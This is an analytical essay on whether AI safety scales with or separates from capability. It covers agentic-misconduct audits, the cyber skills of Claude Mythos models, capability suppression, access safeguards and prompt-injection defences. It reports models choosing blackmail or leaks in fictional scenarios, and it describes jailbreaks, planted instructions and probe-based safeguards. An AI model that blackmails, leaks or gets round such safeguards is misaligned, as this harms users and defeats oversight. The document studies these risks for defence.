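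A correlation as strong as −0.64 turns up by chance in roughly one of seven such panels. Researchers seldom look at just one pair of measures, and people will want to explain the most striking pair. If researchers check ten pairs of unrelated measures, and the pairs are independent of each other, the chance that at least one correlation looks this strong is about 78 per cent.

Related models make the problem worse because they share much of their training and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. Eight of the 26 chat models in the 2024 study were different sizes of Qwen 1.5. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole model families when they calculated their margins of error. Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis with one developer left out at a time. Even with the larger panel, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm then ranged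 from −0.22 to +0.39, so the estimate of +0.02 is also imprecise.

### Capability and misconduct in the 2026 audit

Wang and colleagues also tested whether more capable models behave worse in fictional scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone or leak confidential information. They measured capability by averaging each model's standardised results on MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Each model made 100 decisions. Mistral Large chose to blackmail or leak in 85 of them, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1.

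Among the first 21 models, capability correlated with avoiding this misconduct at about −0.45, which would mean that more capable models misbehave more. The researchers then added 19 models, and the correlation weakened to −0.16, a typical size for a chance correlation with 40 models. Among the new models alone, the correlation was +0.07.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that the link has disappeared in newer models. The 95 per cent interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero, as do the intervals for the 21-model and 40-model correlations. The fairest reading is that nobody has established a link in either direction. The capability measure did predict success on a set of customer-service tasks for agents, with a correlation of +0.60, so the weak result for misconduct isn't simply due to a useless measure.

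The audit also included a jailbreak test. Its correlation with capability was +0.08 at first and +0.34 with 41 models, whereas the 2024 study found negative correlations for jailbreaks. This suggests that a benchmark's correlation with capability may not hold for later models, though the results don't contradict each other because the two studies used different attacks and models.

Six developers had at least four models in the sample. Within each developer, capability correlated with safety as follows.

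| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |

Weighted by the number of models, the averages are −0.14 and +0.26. An average near zero could mean that capability and safety are unrelated at every company, or that they rise together at some companies and move in opposite directions at others. The table looks more like the second case, but each company has only four to eight models, so chance could produce much of the variation. For example, if capability and safety were unrelated, Mistral's four models would still have a one in 24 chance of producing its −1.00.

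The developer mattered more. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues estimated how much of the remaining variation in safety lay between developers. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.34 for blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for jailbreaks. Among three models with about the same capability, o3-mini avoided the misconduct in 99 per cent of its decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 in 19 per cent. Affonso's games showed a similar pattern for cooperation. The data from both studies can't show whether the companies' training is the reason.

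Some evidence also suggests that willingness to do harm is a fairly consistent trait of a model. After adjusting for capability, safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks correlated at +0.72 across 19 models, though the interval is wide, from +0.17 to +0.97. Some agreement would be expected because both tests score compliance with harmful requests. But if they measured only capability, the adjustment should have removed the correlation.

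These findings are exploratory because the researchers planned the later stages after seeing the earlier results. Nobody outside the team can verify when they wrote down their predictions. They ran each model once per test. MMLU and GPQA measure academic knowledge and reasoning rather than planning or tool use, so two models with similar scores may differ a lot as agents. This matters particularly for AgentHarm, which counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

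### What a high correlation implies about separability

Suppose a model's safety score depends on its capability C and on the effort E that its developer puts into that particular kind of safety:

safety = 0.5 × C + 2 × E

Three hypothetical models have capabilities of 40, 60 and 80, and their developers all put in an effort of 10. Their safety scores are 40, 50 and 60, so the capabilities correlation is a perfect +1. If the second developer had doubled its effort, its model would have scored 70 on safety with no change in capability. The correlation is perfect because effort didn't vary, and it can't be used to estimate how much more effort would improve safety. The same would be true if effort varied but always rose in step with capability, as in Epoch AI's contingent world.

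Ren and colleagues write that a benchmark that correlates highly with general capability probably measures capability rather than a distinct safety property. For the Brier score, they show this from the formula. For MT-Bench, the correlation could also arise because the companies with the most computing power worked hardest on pleasing users. The researchers' practical conclusion is better supported. If developers keep building models in much the same way, the next, more capable model will probably score higher on such a benchmark without special work on safety. A company therefore shouldn't present the increase as a safety achievement, and safety researchers may do better to work on problems that greater capability doesn't solve.

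A low correlation doesn't show that two properties are separable. It may come from a noisy test, from scores that hardly differ, or from combining developers whose models move in opposite directions. If the figures for Anthropic and Qwen reflect real trends, Anthropic's next model should be less inclined to blackmail and Qwen's more inclined. Someone who relied on the overall correlation of −0.16 would expect little change in either.

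## Claude Mythos Preview and the origin of its vulnerability-finding

A single release can be a little more informative than correlations across many companies' models, because the same company made both the old model and the new one. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is much better than its predecessors at attacking software, and gave access only to selected partners. If this skill followed from general improvements, other companies should expect it too as they build better programming assistants, but if Anthropic trained it separately, they could leave that training out.

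In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Carlini, Cheng and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train the model to find vulnerabilities. They attribute this ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say make the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them.

### How Mythos Preview compares with earlier models

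In one test, models tried to turn flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test now consists of 250 attempts, five from each of 50 groups of crashes. If the 181 successes come from those 250 attempts, the success rate is 72 per cent. The attacks were easier than real ones because the test left out the sandbox, the layer of defence that isolates a web page from the rest of the computer.

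Almost all of the successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Overall, it could use four distinct flaws, whereas Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another earlier model, scored higher without the two flaws than with them. Anthropic guesses that it had recognised them as the most promising, couldn't exploit them, and did better once it had to try others.

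The older model, Opus 4.6, had already found all the crashes that the test starts from, so the jump from 2 to 181 reflects better exploit development rather than better vulnerability-finding.

A second test covers both skills. Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash it could cause from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, one at tier 3, and none at tier 5. Mythos Preview caused slightly more than twice as many at tiers 1 and 2 (595), along with a handful at tiers 3 and 4 and ten at tier 5.

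On CyberGym, a benchmark where the model gets a description of a known flaw and has to trigger it, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6. That is a clear improvement, but a much smaller one than on Firefox.

### Patching and exploiting

To repair a flaw, a programmer has to work out what input triggers it and what then goes wrong, and an attacker needs the same information. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* points out that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code may want to fix them or to break into a system that runs the code.

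After the diagnosis, though, the programmer has to remove the flaw without breaking the rest of the program, while the attacker has to turn a crash into control, usually by getting past several defences. A month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In internal tests, it almost never succeeded in developing exploits on its own. A model can therefore be good at patching vulnerabilities and very poor at exploiting them, at least for one generation.

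This doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim that the same improvements help with both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. Both skills could depend on general ability, with exploiting needing more of it. But the comparisons above count crashes and exploits, so they don't show whether patching also improved.

### By-product or direct training

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic did train Mythos Preview on cyberattacks, using reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what scores well. Cyberattacks suit this method, which is one reason to suspect Anthropic used it. Checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, so a program can do the scoring. There is also practically unlimited open-source software to practise on, and Anthropic already had suitable test environments because it regularly measures its models'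 cyber skills.

The pattern of gains also suggests that RL contributed. Mythos Preview improved enormously at cyber tasks, substantially at programming and less in most other areas. Making a model larger would probably improve it more evenly, whereas RL on one kind of task can raise performance on that task very quickly, as happened with competition mathematics.

These inferences from outside the company show that direct training was feasible and would have produced scores like these, but they don't show that it took place. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of what it trained the model on. The system card describes the training data only in general terms, as a mix of public web pages, other datasets and text from other models, followed by "substantial post-training". The word "explicitly" also doesn't rule out indirect training. If the model learned to repair thousands of ordinary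 bugs and some of them were security flaws, it practised part of the skill without anyone intending to train it for attacks.

Other developers have trained on such tasks directly. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work* reports that OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, was the first model it trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), about a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a training task in which the agent receives a program and a target bug, and must write an input that triggers the bug. Complex programs can crash in dozens of ways, so the scoring relies on the type of flaw and where in the code the crash occurred. A public bug-finding project supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases for training.

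Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic also had a small research team improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. The team deliberately avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation. The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better* reports that Sonnet 4.5 uncovered new vulnerabilities at a rate of 5 per cent, up from 2 per cent for Sonnet 4. If Anthropic kept using that team's methods or data, some of Mythos Preview's skill at discovery comes from deliberate work, even if Anthropic did no more of it for the new model. In that case, "by-product" describes the model's skill at exploit development better than its skill at discovery, because the team had avoided exploit development.

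It may seem unlikely that general progress would take exploit development from almost nothing to 181 successes in one generation. But a working exploit usually takes several steps, and all of them have to succeed. Suppose that an exploit has ten steps and the model completes each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

P(working exploit) = p¹⁰

At p = 0.70 this comes to about 3 per cent, and at p = 0.95 to about 60 per cent. The probabilities are invented, but they show that a moderate gain in reliability at each step can look like a sudden new skill, so we can't tell from the size of the jump which explanation is right.

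### Epoch AI's cyber index

If cyber skill is simply a by-product of general skill, a model's general capability score should predict its cyber score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides one of the two scores needed to test this, an index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one number per model.

Few models have taken all fifteen benchmarks, which differ in difficulty, so averaging the scores would mislead. Indices of this kind instead estimate the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, using the S-shaped curve from educational testing. Near the top of that curve, small differences in score mean large differences in ability. Going from 97 to 99 per cent takes about as much extra ability as going from 50 to 75. A few faulty tasks can therefore hide a large gap between two strong models.

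Epoch AI partly allowed for this by treating 95 per cent as the maximum score on CyberGym, because about one description in twenty is too vague. It used 65 per cent for ExploitGym, because the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent of its vulnerabilities allow a full exploit.

Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the rise of the index since early 2025. A model's lead over the trend is

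months ahead = (model's score − score on the line at its release date) / monthly rise of the line

If the trend line rose by 2 points a month, a model 14 points above it would be seven months ahead. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about seven months ahead (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). Both models were probably ahead of the trend, but the sizes of their leads are quite uncertain.

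The result doesn't test the by-product claim, because the line shows only the past trend in cyber skill. A model can be seven months ahead of that trend because its general capability is also ahead of its past trend. Testing the claim would require a second line, fitted to earlier models, that predicts cyber skill from general capability. If Mythos Preview scored far above that line, something other than general capability, such as direct training, probably raised its cyber skill.

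General capability rose unusually fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview. Anthropic measures it with its own version of Epoch AI's general index, based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one splits the trend. This makes the by-product claim more plausible, since general and cyber skills jumped together. But the estimate for Mythos Preview has wide error bars because few benchmarks are hard enough for it. Also, if the internal benchmarks include cyber tests, a jump in cyber skill would by itself raise the general index.

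Epoch AI also had scores for an early version of Mythos Preview, which scored very close to GPT-5.5. Much of the lead therefore appeared between two versions of the same model. A larger initial training run can't easily explain that difference, so later training, probably including RL, seems to have mattered a lot. The rival explanation predicts this, but RL on ordinary programming tasks would produce the same result if it made the model more persistent and reliable.

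### Why discovery is harder to judge

Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploit development. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, simulated network attacks and a benchmark on flaws in digital contracts. The best models already scored near the maximum on every benchmark Epoch AI found for vulnerability-finding in source code.

At 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities rated high or critical was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. The increase coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models for finding flaws. The extra searching could have raised the count even if the models had not become better at finding flaws.

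Reports on particular programs conflict. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*, Mozilla fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs in its Firefox browser after a scan with Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview later identified 271 vulnerabilities. That looks like a big improvement, particularly since Opus 4.6 had searched first, but Mozilla didn't set out to compare the models on equal terms, and a longer search with Opus 4.6 might also have found more.

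In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Several AI scanners had reportedly checked curl already, so there may have been few flaws left to find. That would suggest earlier models were already good at finding them.

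Other evidence supports this. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source software with little or no prompting. The security company AISLE says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. AISLE's result is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

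Anthropic's test on open-source projects is the closest to a fair comparison, because every model got a single run at each entry point. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many low-tier crashes as Opus 4.6. This suggests that vulnerability discovery improved, but by much less than exploit development, although a crash isn't always a security flaw and one run may cost more with the newer model.

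Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits also help each other. Cloudflare and the maintainers of curl noted that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at building exploits, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. A company that suppressed a model's exploit development might therefore make it somewhat less reliable at finding vulnerabilities.

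Claude Mythos 5, the next model in the series, shows smaller gains. On a version of the open-source test, it caused a crash in 80 per cent of cases, against 76.7 per cent for Mythos Preview and 61.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. On CyScenarioBench, where a model has to complete a whole attack, the three scored 36.7, 29.2 and 16.6 per cent. Epoch AI collected these figures from Anthropic's own publications.

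### Simulated networks and doubling times

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

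AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If two equally good models make 10 attempts each and succeed nine times in total, chance will produce a gap of three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

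AISI also measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If the horizon of the best models doubles every D months, then after t months it has grown from H₀ to

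H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks since late 2024. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. For software engineering, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. At these rates, the cyber horizon would grow about 5.9-fold in a year and the software horizon about 7.2-fold. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a slightly longer doubling time for cyber tasks of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

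Up to early 2026, cyber skill and software skill grew at about the same pace, as one would expect if cyber skill were a by-product of software skill. But they would also grow together if developers were investing in both, as in Epoch AI's contingent world. At least one developer, OpenAI, was already training on vulnerabilities during this period.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the cyber trend predicted, but adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortens the software doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months. This could mean that cyber skill has started to outpace software skill, which would count against a simple by-product account. However, AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite is too easy to measure how far ahead the model is.

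AISI ran these tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but the results understate what the newest ones can do, since they benefit most from more tokens.

### What a training experiment would have to show

A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on ordinary programming, with security tasks removed, give another copy unrelated training, and compare how well they find and exploit vulnerabilities. If the first copy did much better, training on ordinary programming would be enough to produce the skill. Anthropic hasn't published such a comparison for Mythos Preview.

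*SecureVibe* (2026) offers related evidence in the opposite direction, from security training to general coding skill. It describes a model whose training to write secure code also raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary bug repair. The gain may not come from the security content, however, because the model learned partly from the outputs of other models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, and could have picked up general programming skill from them. Writing secure code is also a different task from finding flaws in someone else's code.

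One result hints that programming skill doesn't automatically bring cyber skill. Meta's *Code World Model* (CWM) specialises in code, yet the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found its performance on cyber tasks similar to or worse than that of other open models. The models compared differ in much more than their training on code, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the specialisation.

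Even in the proper experiment, researchers would find it hard to separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. A missing check on the length of an input is an ordinary bug when it makes a program crash, and a vulnerability when an attacker can use the crash. If researchers removed every such bug from the training tasks, little realistic programming in languages such as C would remain, but if they kept them, the model would be practising on vulnerabilities labelled as ordinary bugs.

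## Attempts to limit cyber skill while raising other skills

A developer that wants a model to be good at programming but not at cyberattacks can intervene at three points. It can filter the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language, facts and code. It can change later training, when the model practises tasks and learns how to behave, by leaving out attack tasks or training against the skill. Or it can leave the skill in the model and control who can use it after release. Only the first two approaches try to separate the skill from the model's other abilities.

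### Filtering the pretraining data

The best evidence on filtering training data comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering documents related to biological weapons out of the training text for some of them. They flagged documents with a keyword list, and in some versions a classifier then checked the flagged documents so that harmless ones could be kept. Because they trained other models on the unfiltered text, the experiment can test the causal effect of filtering.

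The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far longer than models with protections added by later training, because those protections often fail within a few dozen steps.

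In the chat models that Ren and colleagues studied, hazardous biology knowledge correlated strongly with general capability. But the filtering results show that the two can be separated, at least in models of this size. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it.

It's less clear that filtering would work for cyber skill, because it overlaps with ordinary programming far more than hazardous biology overlaps with general knowledge. A model can explain photosynthesis or summarise a medical trial without knowing how to make a virus more dangerous. Vulnerabilities are much harder to separate from ordinary bugs, so a filter could remove malware and published exploits but still leave most of what a model needs to find flaws.

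Missing knowledge is also easier to recover in software than in biology. A model can run a program on thousands of inputs and see which ones cause a crash, whereas it can't test a biological virus from a command line. The results give the model the knowledge that the filter removed, much as a search tool did for the biology models.

The objection is weaker for exploit development, because getting past a browser's defences takes specialised techniques that most programmers never use. If that's right, AI developers should find it easier to limit a model's skill at exploit development than its skill at finding vulnerabilities.

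### Holding back cyber skill in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried to limit cyber skill while training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released on 16 April 2026, a week after announcing Mythos Preview. It "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them relative to its other capabilities. The Opus 4.7 announcement doesn't describe the method or claim that it worked. It describes the model as better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at difficult programming and substantially better at following instructions. Opus 4.7 takes instructions so literally that some prompts written for older models give unexpected results.

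The programming scores below come from the newsletter handyai and the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview*. The cyber scores come from thezvi's blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, which summarises Anthropic's system card. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real bugs) | 80.8 | 87.6 | 93.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (longer programming tasks) | 53.4 | 64.3 | 77.8 |
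| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 74 | 73 | 83 |
| Firefox test (full exploits) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 72 |

Opus 4.7 closed 45 per cent of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Pro and 52 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but none of it on CyberGym and less than 1 per cent on the Firefox test. Successful suppression of cyber skill would produce this pattern, and thinkingaides, in *Patching Bench*, takes the CyberGym result as modest evidence that Anthropic's effort "did something real".

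The fall on CyberGym is too small to mean anything by itself. The blog post *Two Red Bars* puts it at 0.7 points. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks and Anthropic counts only the first attempt at each, so the standard error of a score of 73 per cent is

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 1,507) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 points. What needs explaining is that the score didn't rise while programming improved.

The small drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 on CyberGym depends on a revised score for Opus 4.6. Anthropic first reported 66.6 per cent for that model, and compared with that score, Opus 4.7 gained more than six points. The revision was about ten times as large as the drop. If the revision makes the two models' scores more comparable, the flat result is right, but it also shows how much a CyberGym score can change without any change in the model.

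*Two Red Bars* points out that Opus 4.7 also lost 4.4 points on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, which Anthropic had no evident reason to suppress. A new model can do worse on one benchmark by accident. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 got much further than its predecessor, though it rarely finished. According to thezvi, the rate of partial success rose from 22.8 to 45.2 per cent. Anthropic later put Opus 4.7 at 35.2 per cent, counting full exploits as well, which is still a clear increase. Anthropic's effort to limit cyber skill may have held back vulnerability reproduction, but it doesn't seem to have held back the early steps of exploit development.

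Without safeguards, the next model, Opus 4.8, scored 78.8 per cent on CyberGym and produced full Firefox exploits in 8.8 per cent of attempts. If Anthropic had stopped trying to limit cyber skill by then, the rebound would suggest that the effort had worked on Opus 4.7. If Anthropic was still trying, the effort delayed the gains by six weeks at most. To find out whether it worked at all, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained the same way but without the suppression.

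Opus 4.7 remained useful for security work despite the effort to limit its cyber skill. Anthropic's *Opus 4.7 and Cyber*, a training course for its partners, advertises that the model finds flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, though this doesn't show whether it finds more than Opus 4.6.

HackerOne, a security company, reports that Opus 4.7 improved its system for checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real, and lists better instruction-following among the patterns it noticed. The system's agents have to copy a project, search for the relevant code and trace how data moves through it, and an agent that skips a step may reach the wrong verdict. This suggests that better instruction-following could improve security work even if a developer held the underlying cyber skill constant. However, HackerOne ran the test on its own product, and it still sees a use for Opus 4.6 where missing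 a single flaw would be unacceptable.

### Leaving cyber tasks out of training

A milder approach is not to train on cyber tasks. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity, and attributes the model's cyber skill to general improvements. Anthropic made the same claim about Mythos Preview, and outsiders can't check either claim. But Opus 5 is a useful comparison because it matches or beats Mythos 5 on many general tests. The following results are from tests with safeguards off.

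| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects: any crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source projects: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

The 61.5 per cent quoted earlier for Opus 4.8 on the open-source test is the share of targets on which it failed. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The test has two versions, and models get five attempts at each flaw in each version.

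Opus 5 is almost level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly behind at exploiting them, which fits the objection about overlap. If Anthropic's account is right, leaving out cyber tasks did not visibly limit discovery, which roughly doubled from Opus 4.8. Exploit development also improved greatly, but it stayed further below that of a model with similar general ability.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's weakness at cyber offence partly to "avoiding relevant training". This is plausible, but it would explain the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 only if Mythos 5 received that training. The Mythos models may also be better at long exploits because they are larger. thezvi earlier attributed Mythos Preview's lead in general capability to its extra size.

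The gap also varies with the test. In the version of ExploitBench that prompts a model to keep going, Opus 5 completed an average of 10.1 of the 16 stages of an exploit, close to Mythos 5's 10.8. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on its simulated networks and judged it similar to both Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It completed one network, The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 attempts. On a newer network with basic defences, it got one step further than any earlier model but completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. Attacking a network often involves reused passwords and outdated software rather than new exploits, so a weakness in exploit development may matter less.

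### Restricting access at release

Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with stricter safeguards on Fable 5.1. A user of Fable 5.1 may be unable to get a working exploit that a user of Mythos 5.1 could get, because the safeguards limit access to the model's cyber skill without removing it. OpenAI also restricts the cyber skill of GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

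Anthropic's system for Fable 5, which it also applied to Opus 5 with one change, has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. When it flags a conversation, a separate language model examines the exchange and helps decide whether to block it. Security professionals can apply for exemptions through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic later gave Opus 5.5 safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's.

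Safeguards of this kind can change a score far more than the attempt to suppress cyber skill did. Anthropic ran CyberGym on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 with and without the safeguards.

| Model | CyberGym, safeguards off | CyberGym, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 7.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.8% | 1.0% |

Opus 4.8 had more cyber skill than its predecessor, but the safeguards blocked more of it, so the right-hand column alone makes it look much less skilled. In the Firefox test, neither model scored any points with the safeguards on. Testers therefore have to switch the safeguards off to measure cyber skill and leave them on to measure what an ordinary user can do.

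A successful jailbreak can give a user the skill that access controls were meant to block, and a thief who copied the model could run it without those controls. Filtering the pretraining data would still offer some protection in both cases, which is why O'Brien and colleagues tested it on models that anyone can download and retrain.

The overlap between attack and defence also makes it hard to decide what to block. For Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic blocked exploit development by default but allowed vulnerability detection, because detection has many harmless uses. Fable 5's stricter safeguards blocked vulnerability-finding too. For Opus 5, Anthropic allowed it again in source code, so that customers could secure their own programs, but still blocked it in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. This rule separates requests by their probable purpose, although they require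 largely the same skill. A company can therefore apply it without knowing how to train a model that has only the defensive skills.

The decision to restrict access also does not show whether the skills are separable. Anthropic and OpenAI may have found no way to remove cyber skill without damaging programming skill. But even if removing it were easy, they would have reason to keep cyber skill because defenders want to use it.

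## Instruction-following and resistance to prompt injection

Developers want agents to follow instructions closely, but agents also read text that their users didn't write, and an attacker can plant instructions in it (prompt injection). If models that follow instructions better also obey planted instructions more often, improving instruction-following means giving up some resistance to prompt injection.

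### The argument for a trade-off

The argument runs as follows:

1. The better a model is at following instructions, the more likely it is to carry out an instruction it reads.
2. An agent reads planted instructions along with its user's.
3. The model can't tell whose instruction it is reading.
4. So the better a model is at following instructions, the more likely it is to carry out a planted one.

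The weak premise is that the model can't tell whose instruction it is reading. A model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one long text, but the surrounding software labels each part with its source, which the model may or may not use. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that current models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds rather than by its label. The premise therefore fairly describes many models today, but better training might make it false.

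If a model could tell who each instruction came from, better instruction-following would help it resist prompt injection, because neither the user nor the operator asked for what the attacker wants.

We can put this as a simple formula. Let m be the probability that the model mistakes a planted instruction for a legitimate one, f the probability that it then tries to follow the instruction, and s the probability that it has the skill to finish the job. Then

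P(attack succeeds) = m × f × s

Suppose that m is 0.3, f is 0.7 and s is 0.5, so attacks succeed 10.5 per cent of the time. A successor follows instructions more reliably (f = 0.95) and is more skilled (s = 0.9). If m stays at 0.3, the success rate rises to about 26 per cent. If the developer also reduces m to 0.05, the rate falls to about 4 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the trade-off depends on m staying roughly the same.

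### Ranking instructions by source

Developers try to reduce m by training models to rank instructions by source. Wallace and colleagues proposed such a ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that OpenAI now uses. Messages from the model's provider have the highest priority, followed by those from the product's developer, then the user's, and finally the output of tools, which includes web pages and files.

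The rule goes through the ranks from the top. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

For example, a travel company's developer message requires answers in English, and a user asks the model to summarize a hotel's web page in under 100 words. The acceptable responses are English summaries of under 100 words. If the page contains an instruction to answer in French, no acceptable response follows it, so the model ignores it.

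But suppose the page contains an instruction to recommend the hotel. A short English summary can include a recommendation, so a model that applied the rule literally would comply. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) similarly describes the original training as teaching models to follow compatible instructions and ignore conflicting ones of lower priority. To resist a planted instruction that conflicts with no higher-priority instruction, the model also has to learn to treat a web page only as a source of information.

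Training a model to rank instructions is hard because a model that breaks a high-ranking rule may have ranked the instructions wrongly, or may have found the rule too difficult to follow. Guo and colleagues therefore used easy tasks, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, and had a program check the answers. During training, a second model wrote conflicting messages at a lower rank and adapted them as the first model improved. Some tasks only looked forbidden, such as those involving a password that wasn't confidential, so the model couldn't score well by refusing anything that mentioned a password.

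The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini in this way. Averaged over 16 benchmarks, the model followed the higher-ranked instruction in 94.1 per cent of cases, up from 84.1 per cent before training. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, the share rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent. The model did not improve at handling conflicts between the provider's and the developer's messages.

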